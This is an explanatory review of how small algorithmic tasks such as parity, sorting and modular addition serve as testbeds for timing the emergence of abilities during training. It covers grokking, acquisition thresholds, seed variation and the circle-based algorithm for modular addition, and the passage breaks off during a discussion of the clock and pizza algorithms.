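# Small algorithmic tasks as testbeds for measuring when abilities emerge in training

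## The tasks, and what it means for an ability to emerge

Algorithmic tasks are problems that a short computer program can solve, such as sorting a list of numbers or adding two numbers. Researchers train small neural networks on these tasks to find out when in training an ability appears and what changes inside the network beforehand. This is harder to study in ordinary language models because they learn many abilities at once from an enormous amount of text, and it is hard to tell how much addition, for instance, they have seen by a given point. With generated sums, the experimenter chooses every example, knows every correct answer and can test the network as often as needed. The generated tasks, the models and the rules for measuring abilities together make up a testbed.

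The networks are small enough to train repeatedly with little compute. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used one with about 400,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and pointed out that such experiments can be reproduced quickly on a single graphics processor. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

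### Five tasks with exact answers

| Task | Rule | Input | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Repeat the sequence | 7 2 9 | 7 2 9 |
| Sorting | Put the numbers in ascending order | 7 2 9 4 | 2 4 7 9 |
| Parity | Say whether the number of ones is odd or even | 1 0 1 1 | odd |
| Sparse parity | Count only the ones at certain hidden positions | 1 0 1 1 0 1 (hidden positions 2, 3 and 5) | odd |
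| Modular addition | Add, then keep the remainder after division by a fixed number P | 100 and 50, with P = 113 | 37 |

In sparse parity, the network has to discover which positions count. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines the task with +1 and −1 in place of the bits 0 and 1. The experimenter picks a random set S of k positions out of n, and the correct answer is the product of the inputs at those positions. In the example above, the product is (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1, which stands for odd, although the whole string contains an even number of ones. A rule that uses only two of the three positions in S is right half the time, which is no better than chance. With 50 positions and three in S, there are 19,600 possible sets, and accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close.

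Modular addition works like addition on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Power and colleagues gave the network each number as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 50 lies between 49 and 51, and the network has to learn the order of the numbers from the sums. In Billa's modular task, the network instead has to find the remainder when a single number x, written in ordinary digits, is divided by p.

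*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) calls a task algorithmic when a simple program can calculate the target output for any input. The program that generates the input also computes the exact answer, so no human has to judge the response. Ordinary text has no single correct continuation, since "The capital of France is" can be followed by "Paris" or "a crowded city".

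The program can also generate examples indefinitely. There are 100 million possible lists of eight digits and more than a quadrillion possible strings of 50 bits, so a small network that answers new inputs correctly cannot have stored them all. Tasks with short inputs have far fewer distinct examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, which has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Billa's easiest parity task has four bits and 16 possible inputs, and the hardest has eight bits and 256. A run of 100,000 steps in that testbed draws 6.4 million examples across 24 versions of the tasks, so each eight-bit string appears roughly a thousand times. High accuracy on the eight-bit task therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned the rule or memorized the answers.

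### How a small network learns a task

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is a search for weights that make the outputs right. Most of these testbeds use the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its input is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single characters or whole numbers in the small tasks. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues used an input of three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and the network gives its answer at the position of "=".

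The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information from one position to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how this works. For every position, the network computes three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query with another position's key to get a score for the pair. It then scales the scores and converts them into positive weights that add up to one, which are called the attention pattern. The position that supplied the query receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. To copy 7 2 9, for example, a network can put nearly all the weight on the 7 when it produces its first output token, then on the 2, then on the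 9. A second component of the layer transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token it could output.

Loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the network gives the correct token probability p. This is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the network answers correctly. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the answer is still wrong as long as some other token has a higher probability.

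In one training step, the computer calculates the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. A run consists of thousands of such steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers test the network as it was at each stage. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Barak and colleagues found that the time a network needs to learn sparse parity depends heavily on the random starting weights and much less on the random draw of examples.

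Experimenters also have to decide whether to train on fresh data or a fixed set. Barak and colleagues mostly used fresh data, drawing a new batch at every step. Nanda and colleagues trained on a fixed 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,800, making 40,000 passes over them and keeping the remaining pairs for testing. A network can memorize a fixed set, in which case its accuracy on the training pairs doesn't show how well it will do on pairs it hasn't seen. With fresh data from a large enough space, memorizing is of little use, and the training loss is a fair measure of performance on new inputs.

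### Emergence in training, emergence with scale, and grokking

The word "emergence" covers several phenomena. Nanda and colleagues, for example, apply it to abilities that arise from more parameters, training data or training steps.

An ability emerges in training when it appears during a single run. To measure this, researchers test the checkpoints in order and record the acquisition step, when the model first meets a stated standard on the task and keeps meeting it. An ability that improves gradually over half the run also has an acquisition step. In Billa's testbed, acquisition steps range from 100, for the largest model comparing two numbers, to 56,000, for a model with 7.4 million parameters multiplying two-digit numbers. Small tasks let researchers measure this kind of emergence directly, with a precision set by the spacing of the checkpoints.

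To study emergence with scale, researchers compare separate models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Each point on their kind of graph is a different model, and the horizontal axis shows size or computing power instead of training steps. Small tasks can test for this kind of emergence only if the experimenter trains models of many sizes, and even the largest of these are far smaller than large language models. Emergence with scale may also be rare in this range. Of Billa's 144 combinations of task, level and model size, 142 reached the standard. One of the two failures was a run that Billa cut short to save computing power. The other was the smallest model's failure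 to multiply two-digit numbers, which fits the definition, though that model might also have succeeded with a longer run. Size mostly affected timing, with larger models generally reaching the standard earlier on the harder tasks.

Grokking is a special case of emergence in training, in which a model generalizes long after it has fitted its fixed training set. Recognizing it requires tracking accuracy on both training and held-out examples. Training accuracy approaches 100 per cent early, while held-out accuracy stays near chance and climbs only much later, after about a thousand times as many steps in the best-known example, from Power and colleagues. Experimenters can measure grokking directly on small tasks if they hold some examples back. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have seen it in pure form almost nowhere else.

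Grokking differs from a loss plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls before it drops sharply. During a plateau the network fails on both training examples and new ones, whereas in grokking it has already learned the training examples while it still fails on new ones. On sparse parity, Barak and colleagues produced plateaus by training on fresh batches and grokking by training on small fixed samples, so which one an experimenter sees can depend on how the data are supplied.

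### From whether to when

Copying and sorting were first used to test new architectures. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network to an external memory it could read and write, to test whether the combination could learn a procedure from examples alone. They trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors and then gave it longer ones. It copied 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120, it duplicated one vector, which shifted everything after it by one position. A long short-term memory network, an established design with no external memory, copied almost perfectly up to length 20 but failed on longer sequences. In the sorting task, the network received 20 vectors, each with a random priority, and had to return the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues did plot learning curves, but they used them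 to compare architectures. They took good performance outside the range of the training data as the sign that a network had learned a program.

Copying, reversing, sorting and multi-digit arithmetic then became standard benchmarks for sequence models, as Power and colleagues recount, usually with unlimited data and with longer inputs as the test of generalization. Around 2022 the emphasis moved from whether a network can learn a task to when it does. Power and colleagues restricted the data and kept training long after the network reached perfect training accuracy. Barak and colleagues set out to explain training time, and asked what happens inside a network during the long period when its error does not change. Billa's testbed belongs to this later work, and its stated advantage is that control over the tasks fixes when each ability arrives. Interest in timing is older, though, and Barez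 and colleagues point to theoretical work from 2014 on simplified "deep linear" networks, which tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

### Warning before an ability appears

The practical reason for studying when abilities emerge is the hope of advance warning. If an ability can appear after a little more training, a reassuring test result halfway through a run gives limited assurance about the finished model. Barez and colleagues make this argument about hazardous capabilities. A signal inside the network that changed before the behaviour did would give developers time to test more closely, change the data or stop the run. Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" for a quantity that changes before performance does, and later researchers compute it from the model's internals. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all such studies so far, researchers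 analyse the finished mechanism, derive a signal from it and then check that signal against saved checkpoints. This is an easier test than predicting an ability that nobody has yet observed.

Nanda, Barak and their colleagues argue for using exact tasks, because when the correct solution is known, researchers can look for its parts inside the network and watch them form while accuracy stays flat. Sceptics reply that many sudden jumps come from how ability is measured. Accuracy that gives no credit for nearly perfect answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Averages over many examples or runs can also misrepresent how an ability develops.

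The remaining position is that researchers who want to understand language models should study natural pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes this approach with Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For ten seeds at each model size, it records the step at which the model's top prediction for a given prompt first becomes correct. One prompt requires the model to continue a repeated sequence. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied across seeds for models of the same size, and some of the smaller models never succeeded.

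## How a testbed is built: difficulty levels, input sizes and the test for acquisition

An acquisition step depends partly on the network and partly on decisions the experimenter makes before training starts. These include how to make a task harder, whether to train on several tasks together, how often to save a checkpoint, what score counts as success and how many runs to do. Billa's testbed is a useful example because the paper describes most of these decisions in detail and lists an acquisition step for each task, level and model size.

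*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reported on five of the six transformers, the largest of those five having 85 million parameters. The latest version covers all six.

### Eight tasks at three levels

Every example is written as the task name, the input, an equals sign and the answer, all split into single characters. The loss covers only the answer, so failing to predict the random digits of the input does not increase it. At each step the generator draws 64 new examples, sampled evenly from the 24 combinations of task and level. At every checkpoint Billa tests the network on 1,000 examples of each combination. The acquisition step is the first of three consecutive checkpoints with an accuracy of at least 50 per cent.

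The table shows the earlier version's figures for the smallest network and the 85-million-parameter network, with the three levels ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Task | Levels | Acquisition steps, 405,000 parameters | Acquisition steps, 85 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 3, 5, 8 digits | 700; 800; 800 | 400; 500; 600 |
| Reversing | 3, 5, 8 digits | 600; 700; 700 | 400; 500; 600 |
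| Comparing two numbers | 1, 2, 3 digits each | 1,400; 300; 300 | 400; 200; 100 |
| Parity | 4, 6, 8 bits | 4,000; 2,500; 1,000 | 900; 800; 300 |
| Sorting | 3, 5, 8 digits | 800; 1,100; 1,800 | 400; 600; 1,600 |
| Addition | 1, 2, 3 digits each | 2,000; 7,500; 19,500 | 1,100; 2,600; 11,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | divisors 2–7, 7–13, 13–23 | 3,000; 8,400; 16,000 | 1,200; 3,200; 6,100 |
| Multiplication | 1×1, 1×2, 2×2 digits | 1,400; 8,100; never | 600; 4,100; 39,000 |

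The networks learn harder levels later in sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Length hardly affects when they learn copying and reversing. In comparison and parity the order is reversed, and they learn the easiest level last. The larger network learns the hardest level of modular arithmetic at step 6,100 (6,000 in the latest version), while the smallest learns it at step 16,000.

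The two networks differ in training as well as size. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and Billa gave the three smallest networks three times the peak rate of the two larger ones. The larger networks also trained for 200,000 steps instead of 100,000, with the rate falling more slowly. In every run the rate climbs to its peak over the first 1,000 steps. The acquisition steps for copying, reversing and most of the comparison results fall within that period, so they partly reflect how quickly the rate rises.

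### What a difficulty level changes

Billa makes a task harder by lengthening the input or widening the range of numbers. Both are easy to set, but they usually change several things at once. Copying eight digits instead of three also lengthens the answer, which counts as correct only if every character is right, whereas a parity answer is one word regardless of the number of input bits. The same level therefore doesn't represent the same difficulty in every task.

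In modular arithmetic, the difficulty level determines which divisors the network has to handle. The easiest level uses 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the remainders for 2 and 5 depend only on the last digit of the number. By a calculation from Billa's task definitions, a network that had learned only those two divisors and always answered 0 for the others would score about 63 per cent and count as having acquired the level. At the hardest level, too, getting two of the four divisors completely right is enough to pass. The divisor 7 appears in both the first and second levels, and 13 in both the second and third.

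How the generator draws its examples also matters. If it picks two three-digit numbers at random, their first digits differ eight times in nine. A network that compared only the first digits, and guessed when they matched, would be right about 94 per cent of the time. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), which trains small transformers on four arithmetic tasks, avoids this problem by sorting pairs into five equally common groups by how many leading digits they are sure to share. In one group the numbers are identical, so 20 per cent of the training examples are ties. On this data, the first-digit rule would be right only about half the time.

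Addition has a similar problem. When the generator draws both numbers evenly from 0 to 999, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two single-digit numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) therefore gives extra weight to shorter numbers. For three-digit sums, it also discards some draws so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries are equally common. If the numbers were simply drawn evenly, about 17 per cent of sums would have no carry and about 14 per cent would have three.

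Balancing makes rare cases common enough to learn and to test. It also means that the experimenter sets how often they appear, so the measured acquisition step applies to that mixture of cases and might change with another. Reporting accuracy separately for each number of carries, or each length of shared prefix, makes it easier to see which part of a task the network has learned.

### When memorizing is possible

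Each of Billa's batches has 64 examples split among 24 combinations, so each combination gets about 2.7 examples per step. Multiplying this by the acquisition step gives the number of examples the network had trained on for that combination by then. Dividing the result by the number of possible inputs gives the average number of times it had trained on each input. The paper doesn't include either figure. The table below gives estimates of both for the network with 85 million parameters, assuming that two-digit numbers run from 10 to 99 and three-digit numbers from 100 to 999, as they do in Billa's comparison task.

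| Task | Possible inputs | Examples drawn by the acquisition step | Average appearances of each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-bit parity | 16 | 2,400 | 150 |
| Eight-bit parity | 256 | 800 | 3 |
| Modular arithmetic, hardest level | 724 | 16,300 | 22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 8,100 | 104,000 | 13 |
| Three-digit addition | 810,000 | 29,300 | 0.04 |
| Copying eight digits | 100 million | 1,600 | 0.00002 |

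Modular arithmetic has few possible questions because Billa draws the number x from 0 up to ten times the divisor. The divisors 13, 17, 19 and 23 give 131 + 171 + 191 + 231 = 724 different questions.

When the network reached 50 per cent accuracy on three-digit addition, it had trained on at most 4 per cent of the possible sums, so it must have learned something that carries over to new sums rather than just storing answers. The same is true of copying eight digits. For the other four tasks, the network could have memorized the answers. Two-digit multiplication, the last ability to appear in Billa's testbed, isn't necessarily the most advanced reasoning there, because the network had trained on each product 13 times and could have memorized them.

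These counts show where memorizing is impossible, but not whether it happened where it was possible. The smallest network had about 50 parameters per two-digit product and trained on each product about 33 times, yet its accuracy on them never reached 50%.

A held-out set would help settle the matter, but Billa does not mention one when describing how the data are generated and tested. The test questions come from the same generator as the training examples, and Billa describes no step that would keep a question from appearing in both. For the smallest tasks, overlap is certain. There are only 16 four-bit strings, so a test of 1,000 repeats each one about 60 times, and the network sees all 16 within its first few dozen training steps.

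Holding out examples causes two problems when the input space is small. With four-bit parity, holding out four strings leaves only twelve for training, and the held-out score can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Restricting the training set can also produce grokking, as Barak and colleagues found with sparse parity, so the split may change the timing being measured. Longer inputs avoid both problems. At 20 bits, parity has about a million possible strings, so an experimenter could hold out several thousand without noticeably reducing the training data. However, full parity on 20 bits may be much harder to learn.

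### Mixed or separate tasks

Billa trains one network on all 24 combinations at once. A single run can yield up to 24 acquisition steps from the same starting weights and learning-rate schedule, which makes it easier to compare the order in which abilities emerge within that run. Training on all combinations together also uses less computing power. Training all five networks took about 50 hours on one consumer graphics card.

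When a network trains on a mixture of tasks, the number of steps is a poor measure of how many examples a task needs. When the smallest network acquires the hardest level of modular arithmetic at step 16,000, it has seen about 43,000 examples of that level. A run on that level alone, with the same batch size, would supply as many in 667 steps. The network might not learn the level in that many steps, however, because tasks trained together affect one another.

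*Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) tests this on in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Transformers trained on several families of functions left their loss plateaus sooner than transformers trained on one, though not every pairing of tasks showed this benefit. An acquisition step measured in a mixed run is therefore specific to that mix of tasks. Removing multiplication from Billa's testbed, for example, could change when addition appears.

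Mixing also leaves less independent evidence. The earlier version of the paper has 120 combinations of task, level and size. Billa estimates that these amount to about 40 independent observations, because the levels of one task are related and networks of similar size train in similar ways. Training each task alone would show which results depend on the mixture, but would require many more runs.

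### Spacing the checkpoints

Billa saves a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that, for a total of about 206 in a run of 100,000 steps. Testing each checkpoint on 24,000 questions produces almost 5 million answers, compared with 6.4 million training examples.

Checkpoints need to be dense early in training because the network learns half the tasks within roughly the first 1,000 steps. Even there, the spacing is coarse for the tasks it learns fastest. An acquisition step of 100 means that the network passed at the first checkpoint after the start, so it could have learned the task at step 20 or step 90. At step 56,000, the uncertainty is 2,000 steps, or less than 4 per cent.

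The test also gets stricter as training goes on, because the checkpoints are further apart. Three consecutive checkpoints span 200 steps early in the run, 1,000 in the middle and 4,000 near the end, so a late ability has to last 20 times as long as an early one to pass. The test is therefore least strict for the early tasks, which include parity and comparison, where lucky scores are most likely.

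When the checkpoints already exist, a binary search takes less compute. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* runs one on Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If the model fails at the middle checkpoint, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half, so it finds the first success in about eight tests. The estimated time of acquisition is the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before. The method relies on the model not losing a task once it has learned it. Testing every checkpoint takes far more compute but would reveal an ability that comes and goes.

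### A threshold close to chance

A score of 50 per cent is well above chance in some tasks but not in others. A network that always gave the same answer would score almost zero on eight-digit copying and about 6 per cent on the hardest level of modular arithmetic. Parity has only two answers, odd and even, so guessing scores 50 per cent, which is exactly Billa's threshold.

A network can pass the test repeatedly without having learned anything about parity. On any set of parity questions, either "always odd" or "always even" is right at least half the time. Billa uses the same 1,000 questions at every checkpoint, so a network that settles on the more common answer passes every time.

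Comparison has three possible answers (less, equal and greater), but two randomly drawn three-digit numbers are equal on average only once in 900 pairs. A network that always answered "greater" would therefore score 49.9 per cent on average. The same strategy would average 49.4 per cent with two-digit numbers and 45 per cent with single digits, where a tenth of the pairs are ties.

This could explain why the easiest comparison task is the last to pass the threshold. On single digits, always giving the same answer falls five percentage points short, so the network has to learn something to pass. On longer numbers, always giving the same answer can be enough to pass or come very close. In the earlier version, single-digit comparison was the slowest of the three levels at all five model sizes, which is consistent with this explanation.

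The parity results are irregular, which also suggests guessing. For six bits, the acquisition steps from the smallest network to the largest are 2,500, 900, 3,900, 100 and 800. For eight bits, they are 1,000, 900, 200, 900 and 300. There is no steady trend with network size, and the order of the levels changes from one network to the next. Billa suggests that such patterns reflect interactions between task structure and model capacity. But a network that guessed afresh at each checkpoint would begin a run of three passing scores within the first 1,000 steps about 58 per cent of the time, and 12 of the 15 parity results in the earlier version fall within that period. In the latest version, accuracy on parity and comparison just before acquisition is about 49 per cent, so the recorded event may be a change of only one or two percentage points around chance.

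Billa's first choice of threshold was lower still. A draft of the paper required only 10 per cent accuracy at five consecutive checkpoints, because random guessing from the output vocabulary would score below 1 per cent on all eight tasks. That is true of a network that picks characters at random, but one that has learned only that the answer to a parity question is always "ODD" or "EVEN" scores about 50 per cent, and this is much easier to learn than parity. The draft's acquisition steps for parity fall from 600 in the smallest network to 200 in the largest, probably because they record when each network learned the form of the answer.

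Billa also checked thresholds from 30 to 70 per cent and different requirements for the number of consecutive checkpoints. At 70 per cent, 119 of the 120 combinations still counted as acquired. This is good evidence that the networks eventually learn parity and comparison to some extent. It doesn't establish the timing, because the check counts acquisitions without listing how far each one moved. Other results depend on the threshold. On the smallest network, an internal measure changes before the ability appears in 71 per cent of tasks at a 50 per cent threshold, and in all of them at 60 per cent.

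Researchers who study animal learning have long had to allow for guessing. *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* calculates how likely a bird was to meet the learning criterion by luck. In a ten-trial session, 24 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong choices meet it, or about 2 per cent. Each session gives the bird another chance, so the analysis also adjusts for the number of sessions. A bird that only guessed would have about a 21 per cent chance of meeting the criterion at least once in ten sessions. A network tested at 100 checkpoints in its first 10,000 steps has many more chances to meet a criterion by luck.

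### How much runs differ

In the latest version, Billa reports that acquisition steps vary between seeds by 300 to 3,600 steps. The drop from 16,000 to 6,000 steps in modular arithmetic is far larger, although the change of learning rate could have caused it. Smaller differences mean little. In the earlier version, the network with 25 million parameters acquires the same task 400 steps before the one with 85 million, but another seed might easily reverse that order.

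The latest version reports two different steps at which the smallest network acquires three-digit addition. The main results list step 7,500. In a separate experiment, Billa stops some layers from changing during the first 1,000 steps, and the ordinary run used for comparison acquires the task at step 19,500. The gap of 12,000 steps is more than three times the largest stated spread. The earlier version lists 19,500 in both places and 7,500 for two-digit addition, so the 7,500 in the latest version could be a misplaced entry. If it comes from a second run, the stated spread is much too narrow for this task.

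Freezing the layer nearest the output delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, and freezing the one nearest the input brought it forward to step 11,500. If ordinary runs can differ by 12,000 steps, as the two ordinary figures do, the seed could explain the improvement of 8,000 steps, and the delay of 14,000 is only slightly larger than that difference. In the network with 7.4 million parameters, the same experiment moved addition by 2,200 to 3,300 steps, which is within even the stated spread. Separating the effect of freezing from ordinary variation would take several seeds for each condition.

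A few seeds may not be enough, because the results don't always cluster around an average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies tasks in which a model has to handle longer inputs than it was trained on. Across seeds, the models fall into one group that performs well and another that performs poorly, so the average would describe hardly any of them. If an experimenter uses only one seed, a plot of performance against model size may show a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into.

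Whether such a split is visible depends on the number of seeds. If one run in five never learns a task, an experiment with three seeds has a 51 per cent chance of missing every failure. With ten seeds, the number used for each Pythia size in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the chance is 11 per cent. Ten seeds for each of Billa's five networks would take about 500 hours of training on the same graphics card, which is a lot for one person but much less computation than training a language model requires.

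### Rules for building a testbed

Before training, an experimenter should count the possible inputs at each level and estimate how often the network will see each one. If every input will appear several times before the expected acquisition step, the experimenter should hold out a test set, enlarge the input space or claim less about what the network has learned. The experimenter should also look for shortcuts, such as comparing only the first digit, and choose test questions that those shortcuts get wrong.

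The passing score should depend on chance. One way to do this is to rescale accuracy as

s = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the network's accuracy and c is the best score that a single fixed answer can achieve. Guessing then gives 0 and a perfect network gives 1 on every task. Requiring s = 0.5 means 75 per cent accuracy on parity, about 73 per cent on single-digit comparison and 53 per cent on the hardest level of modular arithmetic. A network that has learned only a shortcut can still pass, so this doesn't replace the choice of good test questions.

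A statistical rule is more sensitive for detecting the first sign of learning. *The contributions of entorhinal cortex and hippocampus to error driven learning*, a study of animals learning to link places with scenes, dates learning to the first trial at which the lower 95 per cent bound of the estimated learning curve rises above chance and stays there for the next three trials. Chance was 25 per cent with four targets and 33 per cent with three. On 1,000 independent parity questions, accuracy would have to reach about 53 per cent for a comparable bound to rise above chance.

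Four-bit parity shows why the test questions have to be independent. A network that is right on nine of the 16 strings scores about 56 per cent however many times the test repeats them, and random guessing would do at least as well 40 per cent of the time. A better test uses each string once and requires at least 13 correct answers, which guessing would achieve about 1 per cent of the time. Since the network takes the test at many checkpoints, the threshold should be higher still, or the network should have to meet it over a fixed number of training steps.

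Checkpoints should be closest together at the start of training and grow steadily further apart. If each checkpoint's step number is 5 per cent higher than the last, about 190 checkpoints, fewer than Billa saved, cover steps 10 to 100,000 with constant relative precision. Each condition needs its own set of seeds, and the results should list every run, including those that never passed. Recording the number of examples of each task as well as the number of steps would make mixed and single-task runs easier to compare. Keeping the full accuracy curves lets other researchers apply a different threshold without retraining the networks.

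## The case for exact tasks: measuring hidden progress on modular addition

The strongest argument for exact tasks is that researchers who know a correct algorithm can measure how much of it a network has built before its answers improve. Modular addition is the best-known example. All the possible questions fit in one table, so an experimenter can test the network on every question it hasn't trained on, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out.

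### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues set up each task as a table with blanks. For arithmetic modulo 97, the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 96, and each cell holds the result of applying the operation to its row and column numbers. They trained the network on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest.

Their best-known run used division. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number from 0 to 96 that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. Since y can't be 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. The network trained on half of them and got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000. Up to that point, its loss on these held-out cells rose as it became more confident in wrong answers. The loss then began to fall, but the network took close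 to a million steps in total to get nearly all of the held-out cells right.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalization can come. Most of their experiments used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this one did not.

The delay grows quickly as the training share shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of 14,400 cells, one for each ordered pair of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. With between 25 and 30 per cent of the cells in the training set, each one-point reduction in that share raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make the time five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training cells hardly changed. With much larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose together. For one complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo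 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as positions on circles. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where 5 + 4 is 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2.

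The network begins by placing each number on a circle. Each step from one number to the next is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of its angle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2π/7. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.

Next, it adds the angles. The sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it uses two trigonometric identities:

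cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the first gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. The neighbouring answers have scores fairly close to 1, so the network repeats the calculation on other circles and adds the scores. On a circle with frequency 2, each number lies two sevenths of a turn from the last, so different wrong answers score close to 1.

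| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second circle raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, one circle is much less reliable. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

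A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also altered the scores directly, which is a stronger test than a good fit. Removing the five frequencies made the network do worse than random guessing, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70 per cent. Networks from four other seeds showed the same pattern with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between seeds.

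### Two losses and three phases

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it earlier checkpoints contained. They used a Fourier transform, which splits the table of scores into waves of different frequencies, and defined two losses.

The restricted loss measures how well the network would do using only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as the circle algorithm becomes able to produce the answers by itself. The excluded loss measures how well the network does on the training pairs without the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few does little harm to a network that has memorized. The excluded loss rises as the training answers come to depend on the circle algorithm.

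The two measures divide the main run into three phases. The network sees the whole training set at every step, so each step is one pass through the data.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
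| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 steps, the training and test losses showed almost no sign that the network was replacing memorized answers with a general method. The sudden improvement came only in the cleanup phase, as weight decay gradually removed what remained of the memorized solution, which had been distorting the answers to new pairs.

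*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) repeated the measurement with 29 seeds and a checkpoint every 250 steps. The restricted loss reached the midpoint of its change about 1,970 steps before the network generalized, and the excluded loss about 1,030 steps before, each give or take 650. Both usually changed early enough to serve as a warning, but the excluded loss's lead varied enough that the warning would have been short in some runs.

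Using either loss as a warning also requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They suggest instead computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value, which produces curves that look broadly similar. A researcher would still have to know in advance that the network would use circles, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for predicting when the jump will come.

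### Clocks and pizzas

A measure built around one algorithm could miss another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that a small change in architecture led to a different algorithm. Their standard transformer added angles, as Nanda's did, which they call the clock algorithm. In a second model, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. This model also placed the numbers on circles but then took their midpoint, which they call the pizza algorithm.

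The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line it is on. The score for a candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

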